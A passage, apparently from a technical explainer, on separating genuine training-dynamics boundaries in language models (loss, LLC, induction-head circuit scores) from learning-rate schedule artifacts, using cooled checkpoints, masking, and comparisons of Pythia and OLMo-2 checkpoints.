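| Loss and LLC with the peak at step 3,000 or 6,000 | turn at the new peak | turn near the new peak | turn at the new peak and again near step 4,500 |
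| Circuit score in the same runs | no jump | jumps near step 2,800 or 5,700 | jumps near step 4,500, or near 3,900 and 5,100 if accumulated rate sets the timing |
| Circuit score in the fork held at 0.0009 | no jump | no jump, unlike in the original | jumps near step 4,500 |
| Loss and LLC of cooled checkpoints | no turn | turn remains | turn remains |

A real run can fit more than one column. If cooling shrinks the turn without removing it, the schedule probably exaggerated a real change, and the cooled curve gives the better estimate of its size. The circuit score also has to measure the right circuit, since a flat score for induction heads would not rule out a change elsewhere in the network.

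### What public checkpoints allow

Researchers who cannot retrain a model can still plot its learning rate η beside each detector's curve, since the configuration file usually gives η at every step. They can also compute the gradient norm at each checkpoint on a fixed set of text. A jump in the norm while η changes smoothly may indicate a spike or a change in the data. Checkpoints miss most short spikes, so a published step-by-step log of the loss and gradient norm is more useful.

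Masking means leaving out the checkpoints around each schedule event, including those saved while curvature and jitter adjust, and rerunning the detectors. A boundary that remains well outside the masked windows is unlikely to be a direct response to the event. But masking can remove the change under study. In Pythia, a mask from step 512 to step 2,000 would cover the end of warmup and also step 1,000, by which time the induction heads are present.

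Comparing models trained with different schedules comes closest to moving the learning-rate change itself. The two versions of the largest Pythia models allow this comparison, because the learning rate fell to zero only in the older version. A late boundary that appears only in the older version would suggest an effect of the schedule. A boundary that appears at the same step in both versions would be unlikely to come from the last part of the decay.

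OLMo-2 7B had a 2,000-step warmup and Pythia a 1,430-step one, but their training text and batch sizes also differ. If a boundary appears in only one model family, any of these differences could be responsible. It is much harder to attribute a boundary to warmup if it appears in both families after the same number of training tokens, even though their warmups lasted different numbers of tokens.
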